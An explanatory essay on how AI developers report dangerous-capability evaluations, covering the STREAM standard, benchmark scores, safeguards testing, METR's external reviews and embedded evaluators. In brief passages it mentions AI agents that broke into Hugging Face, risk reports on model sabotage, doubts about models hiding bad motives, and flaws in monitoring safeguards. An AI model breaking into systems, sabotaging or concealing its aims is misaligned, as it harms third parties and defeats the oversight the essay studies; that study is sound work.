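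In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue that detailed results help governments avoid both too much and too little caution, and give them time to prepare for abilities that models don't have yet. They also give examples of industries that misled the public about safety. For instance, the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. They don't accuse AI companies of anything similar, but a company's safety claims are weak evidence when it would lose money by reaching a different conclusion.

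### The STREAM standard

STREAM is an attempt to define what a full report contains. The name stands for "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Version 1 covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, in chemistry and biology. Its developers revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

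| Category | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability tested and who might misuse it, the scores that would show the ability to be present or absent, and a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the source of the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
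| Model elicitation | 3 | The version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts scored, who they were and how they took the test, or the reason for leaving them out and another point of comparison |
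| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it, results that would have changed it, near-term forecasts, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing for the rest. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

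One of the criteria that matter most for checking a band concerns the scores that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. An easy test can be good for ruling an ability out, because a model that fails it is very unlikely to manage the real task, but passing it shows much less. In an invented example from the standard, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, so the result could justify reporting it as "below the threshold", but a model that scores above 60% needs further testing before it can be reported as "above the threshold".

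A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. In another invented example, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions. With better supporting software, more computing time and the best of five attempts, it scores 63.7%. If the 60% line applied to this test too, only the first score would rule the ability out.

Real differences between scores can be bigger. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that METR had already scored at 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores weren't directly comparable, but without the details of both set-ups, readers can't tell how much of the gap came from elicitation. Google DeepMind once raised a model's score on its test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow for several attempts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus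 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour found in testing as only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. Readers who don't know how the developer ran the test can't guess how far the potential harm might exceed that bound.

If the human experts a model is compared with were rushed, badly paid or working outside their specialty, they will score lower than they could have, and the model will look more dangerous than it is. STREAM therefore requires developers to describe the experts' qualifications, recruitment, time limits and incentives, and to give a margin of error for both the experts' scores and the model's.

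The last of these criteria, which the standard calls falsification, requires the developer to state which results would have led it to a different conclusion and whether it committed to that interpretation in advance. In the standard's example, a company tells the British and American government institutes before testing that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. The company can still change its mind later, but it has to say so. A statement like this would answer thezvi's objection to Anthropic's CB-2 verdict, that nobody outside the company knows how high the numbers would have to be.

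### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed at the time, and all came out before STREAM. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately. The three researchers then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

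The number of criteria that apply varies by test because some are alternatives. For example, criteria on human graders don't apply to a multiple-choice test. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 criteria for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

The companies could have done much better by copying each other. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report had a test that was at least partly satisfactory, and eight of those criteria had a fully satisfactory example. All three companies used versions of the same virology test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its result without human scores, while the other two did the reverse.

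None of the reports met any of the remaining seven criteria, even partly. Reed and colleagues single out the reports' failure to give sample questions, full details about elicitation, or the specific results that would have overturned the conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving an example question. A reader couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps, which would greatly affect what a high score meant.

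These counts are rough. The people who scored the reports also designed the standard, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgments. They also left out studies that compare how people do on tasks with and without a model's help, which may be better evidence of danger than any benchmark.

Leaving out a detail can make evaluation results look much less alarming. Google DeepMind published a chart comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests with those of earlier Gemini models. The chart showed that the new model was somewhat better, but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores to the same chart. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

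Their corrected chart also has a flaw, which they disclose. On the virology test, the experts had to identify every correct statement, while Gemini only had to choose one answer. The experts would presumably have scored higher on Gemini's easier version, so the comparison on that test makes the model look better than it should. Under STREAM, developers should also describe any important difference between the human test and the AI test.

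The same two versions of the virology test caused the problem with OpenAI's report. On the easier version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would conclude that o3 was no better at solving laboratory problems. When SecureBio later gave both models the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The harder version gives much less credit for partial knowledge. Someone guessing at random would pick the right one of five options 20% of the time, but would correctly judge all five statements true or false only about 3% of the time. Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may have been about as high as models could score on the easier version, which would have hidden the improvement. OpenAI had stated that it used the single-answer format. It can hardly be blamed for not following SecureBio's recommended method, which was published only afterwards, but it could have warned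 readers that the format might hide progress.

Anyone comparing old and new reports can still be misled. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% on the harder version in 2026. Compared with o3's published 59%, that makes OpenAI's models seem to have become slightly worse at virology. But o3 scored 44% on the harder version, almost 12 points below Astra, though the test settings may differ in other ways.

### When the scores don't explain the verdict

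OpenAI published several strong scores for o3 but didn't explain why they put the model below High. It wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It described one of its four biology tests as close to saturation, and o3 matched or clearly beat the human experts on the other three. Those results could just as easily have supported a High rating.

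The other two companies left similar gaps. Google DeepMind stated that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not yet consistently or completely get someone through the main bottlenecks in making a weapon, but it gave scores only from six multiple-choice tests. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released with Opus 4, was below its threshold for biological weapons. The company gave cut-off scores for many of the tests, but mostly didn't explain what the cut-offs meant or which tests had determined its judgment.

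Cybersecurity evaluations had the same problem as biology evaluations. OpenAI argued that its models lacked dangerous cyber abilities, partly on the grounds that they didn't do well enough on professional-level hacking exercises. Deep Research, a product based on o3, had solved 70% of those exercises, and OpenAI didn't state what percentage would have been enough.

Companies may need little effort to provide the missing reasoning, since each must have had some reason for its conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may prefer to weigh all the evidence instead of following a fixed formula. They suggest that it could still publish a non-binding example of results that would have raised the risk level.

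Even well-reported tests may be poor evidence. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* finds that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models quickly reach the top scores on these tests, and it is unclear what the scores imply about the danger. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company could earn every point with badly designed tests if it described them perfectly.

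Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the available evidence made the risk plausible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Anthropic had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule out that further testing would find it. In a case like this, full results may leave readers as uncertain as the company was, but readers can at least see that the company applied the stronger safeguards because of that uncertainty.

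### Results with and without safeguards

A model's answers depend on its safeguards as well as its knowledge. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should publish results from tests both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what an attacker could do after bypassing them or stealing the model. Tests with safeguards show whether the safeguards work. They found that OpenAI had published both for o1, whereas Anthropic had published only results without safeguards for its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and Google only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

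They illustrated the argument with four models. Since they had no access to versions without safeguards, they used chemistry questions harmless enough not to set off the models' filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone trying to make a chemical weapon might send, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
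|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look alike when judged only on knowledge, and o1 looks like the two less knowledgeable models when judged only on compliance. But a thief who stole o1 and removed its safeguards would have a more capable tool than either of those two. Bowen and colleagues chose the cut-offs of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance only for illustration, and don't present the exercise as a real safety assessment.

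The example supports reporting two quantities more than it supports reporting exact scores, because two simple labels, one for knowledge and one for compliance, would also have distinguished GPT-4o from o1. Bowen and colleagues themselves set the minimum at stating whether a model exceeds a pre-specified threshold, and recommend only that companies consider publishing raw scores. But a label of "below 15%" can't show whether the compliance rate is 14% or almost zero, and at 14% a determined attacker could keep asking until the model complied.

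SecureBio's more recent *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers. The most and least cautious models differed by more than 90 percentage points in how often they declined biological requests that they should decline, a difference that a capability band would not show.

Refusals can also make a test understate a model's capability. In separate tests of a model before its release, SecureBio found that two of the strongest models it used for comparison, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, declined between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its sets. A model that declined 60% of the questions and answered 80% of the rest correctly would score only 32%. Unless the developer also publishes the refusal rate, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects refusals or a lack of knowledge.

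Removing the safeguards doesn't always reveal a model's full ability either. In OpenAI's report on o1, the model with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training a model to stop refusing may have made it less capable. This is a good reason to test both versions and publish both scores.

### Reporting in 2026

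In 2025, Reed and colleagues noted that OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally and suggested that it share them more publicly. OpenAI has since done so for its main biology tests in its report on Astra. The report still lacks a rule for combining the tests. OpenAI counted three of the four thresholds for High as exceeded, but didn't state whether two would have been enough.

OpenAI has also started to mark which changes in scores are statistically significant, at least in some tests of whether a model produces prohibited content. In the report on *GPT-5.5 Instant*, the score for handling sexual content fell from 0.857 for the previous model to 0.806, and OpenAI marked the fall as significant. The score for hateful content fell further, from 0.904 to 0.827, but OpenAI did not mark that fall. A likely explanation is that the two categories have different numbers of prompts. Readers who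 saw only the scores would probably have worried more about hateful content, where the fall may be noise.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available up to June 3, 2026. The highest grade for risk assessment was C+, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received. The grade covers how well the companies test their models as well as what they publish, so it can't be compared with a STREAM score. The index also recommends that these three companies and Meta make the thresholds in their safety frameworks measurable.

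Comparing companies is still hard. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to compare the models released in early September, including Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They found that companies often test different things, and that even when two use the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. Publishing full results lets readers see these differences but doesn't remove them.

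Many other companies publish almost nothing. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports on a review by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for only 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and there is no equivalent count for American companies. But even a coarse rating backed by a test would be an improvement for most of these models.

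### Redaction, cost and leaked questions

The most serious objection to full reporting is that some details could help an attacker. STREAM lets developers withhold these details without losing credit if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes that body's statement about them. The standard includes a sample question with the pathogen, the gene and the laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still see that the model had to write a detailed protocol for modifying a pathogen, and how difficult the question was compared with the rest of the test.

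The same arrangement could apply to elicitation techniques, which the Frontier Model Forum's experts disagreed about publishing. Under STREAM, a developer could keep the sensitive ones private while an outsider confirmed that the testing was thorough. Readers would have to trust the outsider for that part of the report, but they could check the rest themselves.

Similar arguments apply to governments. In August 2026, Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated framework for voluntary testing of advanced models. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that officials should conceal details that would aid a cyberattack, but argues that this doesn't justify concealing which models the framework covers or what criteria they have to meet.

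Publishing full results also makes reports longer and more expensive to produce. In Anthropic's Claude 4 report, the section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks fills pages 88 to 103, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Yet none of the tests that Reed and colleagues scored in that report met even half of STREAM's criteria. Meeting all of them would take more pages, particularly since STREAM requires the information to be in a single document.

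McCaslin and colleagues try to keep the burden small with a three-page template. Developers complete one part once per report and the other once per test. Many of the criteria need only a few sentences, and some of the information is already in the paper that introduced the benchmark. McCaslin and colleagues hope that a checklist might even save time for staff rushing to finish a report before a release. This is plausible but unproven. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal for standard reports, recommends studying how much effort these reports take to write and how well readers understand them.

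Reporting a test can also cost much less than running it. In STREAM's invented example of a human comparison, 15 experts each get up to eight hours at $200 an hour, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses, but describing those experts takes only a paragraph. A developer that can't afford the comparison can still meet the standard by explaining why it didn't run one and offering another way to interpret the score.

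Length is a problem for readers too, but they don't all need to read the same document. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common record of results that can be displayed differently for different readers. A company could then put the band at the top and the full results underneath for anyone who wants to check the band.

Finally, publishing a test can ruin it, because later models may be trained on the questions and memorise the answers, and their scores will then overstate what they can do. This is a good reason to keep most of a test private, but STREAM requires only one sample question. Memorising that question would raise a model's score by at most about three percentage points on Anthropic's 33-question test and about a third of a point on the 322-question virology test.

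## The case for bands backed by evidence that outsiders check

A company has to keep some evidence private, including most test questions and any details that would help someone build a weapon. Most people also won't read what it does publish. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, is more than 100 pages long. Given these limits, the third view of reporting is that a company should give the public a short verdict and give specialists as much of the evidence as it can safely release. An independent reviewer would then examine all the evidence, including the unpublished part, and state publicly whether it supports the verdict.

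Here, as under STREAM, outsiders vouch for the test details that a developer withholds, but they also judge the conclusion that the developer draws from its tests.

### One report, several audiences

Companies that report on climate change and human rights already have to write for several audiences at once. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) draws on decades of work on such reports. Sam Wallace works at Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that has drafted recommendations on what companies should disclose about AI, and Dunstan Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include the nonprofit. They point out that investors want to know how AI affects a company's finances, governments need to know how it affects society, and AI researchers need information that helps them make systems safer. A benchmark score may be useful to researchers but probably means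 little to an investor or a policymaker.

Allison-Hope and Wallace take their test for what to include from financial reporting. Information is "material" if leaving it out or obscuring it could reasonably influence the decisions of a report's main readers. By this test, a virology score may be material to a biosecurity researcher but not to a pension fund. Allison-Hope and Wallace don't discuss capability bands, and their argument doesn't justify publishing a band alone. If readers need different information, a company has to supply all of it, though not necessarily in one document.

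The table below divides Anthropic's February 2026 disclosures about one risk into four layers. The risk is that AI models could automate scientific research and cause a catastrophe. Who reads the first three layers is a guess.

| Layer | What it contained | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Public band | "Very low" | Most of the public, journalists, customers |
| Public summary | One column of an overview table, covering the threat, the model's abilities, the safeguards and the rating | Policymakers, investors |
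| Public report, with any redactions marked | Five pages of argument, with test scores and a summary of a staff survey | Safety researchers, other developers |
| Unpublished evidence | The survey's questions, notes on follow-up conversations, internal data on the pace of AI progress | Anthropic staff and a small team at METR |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to redact the public version of a risk report to obey the law, prevent harm, or protect intellectual property or privacy, among other reasons. The company must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text, so they can object if they think the public version is misleading.

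### METR's review of a "very low" rating

Anthropic based its "very low" rating on the limits of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. It argued that the model was not close to fully automating AI research, and it treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields.

Anthropic's tests could no longer settle whether the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had needed a score below 0.6 to rule out equivalence. The rating therefore depended mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether improvements to the surrounding software could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

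Anthropic provided the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring of whether AI progress was speeding up for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR also used material from its earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. Sabotage here means a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

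The public report had mentioned a 50% cut-off, and the questionnaire showed that there was no lower option. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%. Anthropic was therefore trying to support a narrow band, "very low", with answers in a band that covered half the scale. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting staff enter any percentage.

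METR also learned more about how the answers had become unanimous. Five of the 16 employees had first chosen a different answer, as Anthropic disclosed in its model report. The company contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone, but it warned that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

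The argument had problems too. Showing that a model can't fully automate research doesn't rule out a dramatic speed-up in progress, which could still happen if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction. METR also thought Anthropic needed to argue for its assumption that automated research would become dangerous in AI before it did in fields such as biology or cybersecurity.

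METR rated each of the main claims separately. Four of them appear here in shortened form:

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
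| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR agreed with the rating mainly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had tested the model itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would be a true summary of the review, but it would leave out METR's finding that Anthropic hadn't shown the risk to be very low. A one-line summary can therefore omit as much from an outside check as from the original assessment.

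The section contained no marked redactions for METR to assess. But it relied on a questionnaire and internal tests that Anthropic never included in the report, and METR did not review whether the company should have published them. A rule that companies must mark every redaction doesn't cover evidence they left out from the start.

### Why there are two versions

METR began the review on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and delivered two versions on April 27. The original version reviews the report as it stood that day. The updated version accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make in response, which were to clarify that one employee hadn't directly answered and to add that the survey had asked about only "modest" software improvements. It therefore omits one significant issue and one minor issue that the original includes.

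When METR (2026) published both documents in May, it recommended the original. This was sensible, since METR finds no problem in the updated version with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and the miscounted answer appears only in a footnote and an appendix. METR (2026) had used the same arrangement in March, when it reviewed the February and March versions of the sabotage report.

### The 2025 pilot and the August 2026 report

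Anthropic first tried this kind of review in October 2025, with a pilot report in which it rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible". Anthropic (2025) redacted text that it thought would help people misuse models, as well as commercially sensitive text with too little public benefit to justify publishing. METR received the report with and without the redactions, interviewed staff, and had Anthropic complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR's judgment would most depend on. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report.

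METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the scope of the report's redactions, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any disagreement. METR found the redactions small, justified and correctly marked. Of the redacted details, only those on how the models differed from each other and from an earlier model mattered to its assessment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public note that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4. Readers couldn't see the estimate, but they knew that it existed and that METR had taken it into account.

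An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 and 9, a few of them new, because Anthropic revised its report in the meantime. The revisions improved the report, but they also meant that the public saw much less disagreement than there had been. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's team did not accept every remaining concern and chose to publish without waiting for a consensus.

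METR judged the pilot's published evidence rigorous enough to support the conclusion, apart from some doubts about whether the model could have bad motives without revealing them. The following February, it judged the evidence in the automated-research section inadequate. Both ratings included the words "very low", so someone who saw only those words could not have told which one was well supported. This is probably the best evidence for the third view.

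Anthropic's August 2026 risk report seems to have had no comparable outside review. The company's policy requires one only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and has redactions so important that outsiders can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic says no model had crossed that threshold. In April, Anthropic (2026) also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request a review and approve the choice of reviewer. According to Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not requested one, though he thinks it should next time.

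The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic changed its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" in the August report. The public had to take the company's word that the risk was no higher than "low". The compulsory rule would not have helped in February either. The problems METR found were in a section with no marked redactions, about a model that Anthropic considered well short of the threshold.

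### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone reviewing a written report depends heavily on the company's answers. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually on its premises, with access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that inspectors already work on site in banks, nuclear plants and drug factories.

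Small trials came before the pledges. One METR employee spent three weeks examining some of Anthropic's internal systems in March. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but couldn't query the model involved.

METR and Redwood's other engagement at OpenAI shows how little of an embedded review can reach the public. From July 21 to August 11, each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's internal safeguards. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not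 verified this.

Anthropic has since agreed to much more open terms. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays an October TechCrunch report, the METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic also plans two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, but those in the lowest, including SecureBio, still need permission.

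OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact anything merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Depending on the evaluation, OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, which is less access than an employee has.

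Charnock, Williams and colleagues would go further than any of these arrangements. They recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter that set out the evidence, its limitations and any recommendations the company has not addressed. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material. The company would publish its response, and a named senior employee would be accountable for it. Serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency if nobody else acted.

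A clean result also means little if the evaluator had little access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of evaluator access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its replies, and they learn almost nothing else about it. At the middle level, they receive substantial information and a limited view of the model's internal workings. At the highest, they can examine those workings fully, retrain the model, and see comprehensive information about it. The paper treats time separately because it varies so much. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some assessments last more than 20 working days. A published access level would also be a band, but it would help readers judge how much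 weight to give the evaluator's verdict.

### Can the public rely on the reviewers?

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review of the February report, but it allowed publication and made no redactions. When a company has a veto, the reviews that get published may be unusually favourable. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it was never published.

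Some newer agreements have removed the veto. Companies had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers several developers, although METR cautions that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Even without a veto, a company can limit a review by refusing access or declining to renew it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings came out. Such clauses might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but they would bring back much of the problem with a veto.

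Reviewers depend on employees as well as executives. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, describes OpenAI's dismissal of three employees soon after the pledges. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Under its agreement, Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, report OpenAI's refusal to attest.

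Payment creates another conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture seems not to meet that standard.

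Anthropic's policy for reviewers of its risk reports excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company. Anthropic also warns against reviewers who depend "entirely" on it and similar companies, but that wouldn't rule out a large consulting firm with many other clients. It is unclear whether a joint business group counts as a financial interest, or whether Anthropic applies these rules to embedded evaluators at all. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. Anthropic would not pay these nonprofits directly, but it would still choose whom to admit.

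A review can also be out of date by the time it appears. METR's review of the February report covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time METR published it in May, Anthropic had developed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review explicitly excluded. METR's agreement with the rating also relied partly on months of public use, evidence that nobody has when a model is released. A reviewer deciding on release day with only Anthropic's report might well have rejected the same rating.

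Continuous access should shorten the delay, but it requires many more people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell replies that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He would still rather have the six researchers than none. He mainly objects to treating their findings as assurance about the whole company, and METR can partly address this by stating what it didn't examine.

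A more basic objection is that most people can't check METR's work any more than Anthropic's, so they still have to take a verdict on trust. METR's labels are coarse too, and it endorsed "very low" without attaching a probability. But a reviewer with different incentives is less likely to make the same mistakes in the same direction, and METR did find a miscounted answer in the company's main piece of evidence. Specialists can also follow much of METR's reasoning, because it published its objections one by one.

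This reply works only if the outside review is detailed. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether it would publish in full METR's findings on its security incidents. In the OpenAI pilot, the public has only the summary of a 61-page report and can't tell what OpenAI removed. Readers have to trust METR and Redwood almost as much as they would have to trust OpenAI without the review.

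## How much information a band leaves out

Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, offers a way to count what a band can tell a reader. Its unit is the bit. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if the reader thought both answers equally likely, and less on average if the reader could already guess the answer. If a report can take several values, to which the reader gives the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its average information is

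*p*₁ log₂(1/*p*₁) + *p*₂ log₂(1/*p*₂) + …

This sum is largest when the reader considers every value equally likely, so a report in *k* bands carries at most log₂(*k*) bits. OpenAI can place a model below High, at High or at Critical, so its report has three possible outcomes and carries at most about 1.6 bits.

A threshold-only statement has two outcomes and could carry one bit, but it usually carries much less because readers have a good idea of what is coming:

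| Reader's confidence that the model is below the threshold | Bits if the company reports "below" | Bits if it reports "reached" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

Someone who is 95% sure that a new model is below the threshold learns almost nothing when the company confirms it, but a great deal if the company announces that the model is above it. This kind of reporting is adequate as a warning, but much less useful to someone who wants to know how quickly models are approaching the threshold.

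A test score can carry more information than a band. Astra scored 55.78% on 322 virology questions. If each answer is marked right or wrong, there are 323 possible scores, which allows up to 8.3 bits. Much of that is noise. If the questions are a random sample of such problems, the 95% interval is about 11 percentage points wide, and only about nine such intervals fit between 0 and 100. By this rough count, the score carries a little over three bits, about twice the maximum for OpenAI's three outcomes, and it comes from only one of the eight tests OpenAI used to decide the model's level in biology.

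Bits measure how much a message narrows down the possibilities, but the detail a band leaves out doesn't matter if the only decision at stake changes exactly at the cut-off. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, so it introduced stricter security controls and paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet them. Whether Astra was slightly or far above the threshold made no difference to that decision.

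### When ability grows inside a band

Suppose a company measures ability by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. Suppose also that this length doubles every four months, and that the company reports it in bands, one of which runs from 4 to 64 hours with an open-ended top band above it. These figures are only an illustration, but they show how long a label can stay the same:

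| Months since the model entered the middle band | Task length | Reported band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | Middle |
| 8 | 16 hours | Middle |
| 16 | 64 hours | Top |
| 28 | 512 hours | Top |
| 40 | 4,096 hours | Top |

For 16 months the company would truthfully report no change, while its models went from completing tasks that take a person half a day to tasks that take eight working days. The models would then enter the top band, and the report would never change after that. Two years later, they would be completing tasks that take a person about two working years, but the label would still be "top", and once everyone expects that label, the report carries zero bits of information.

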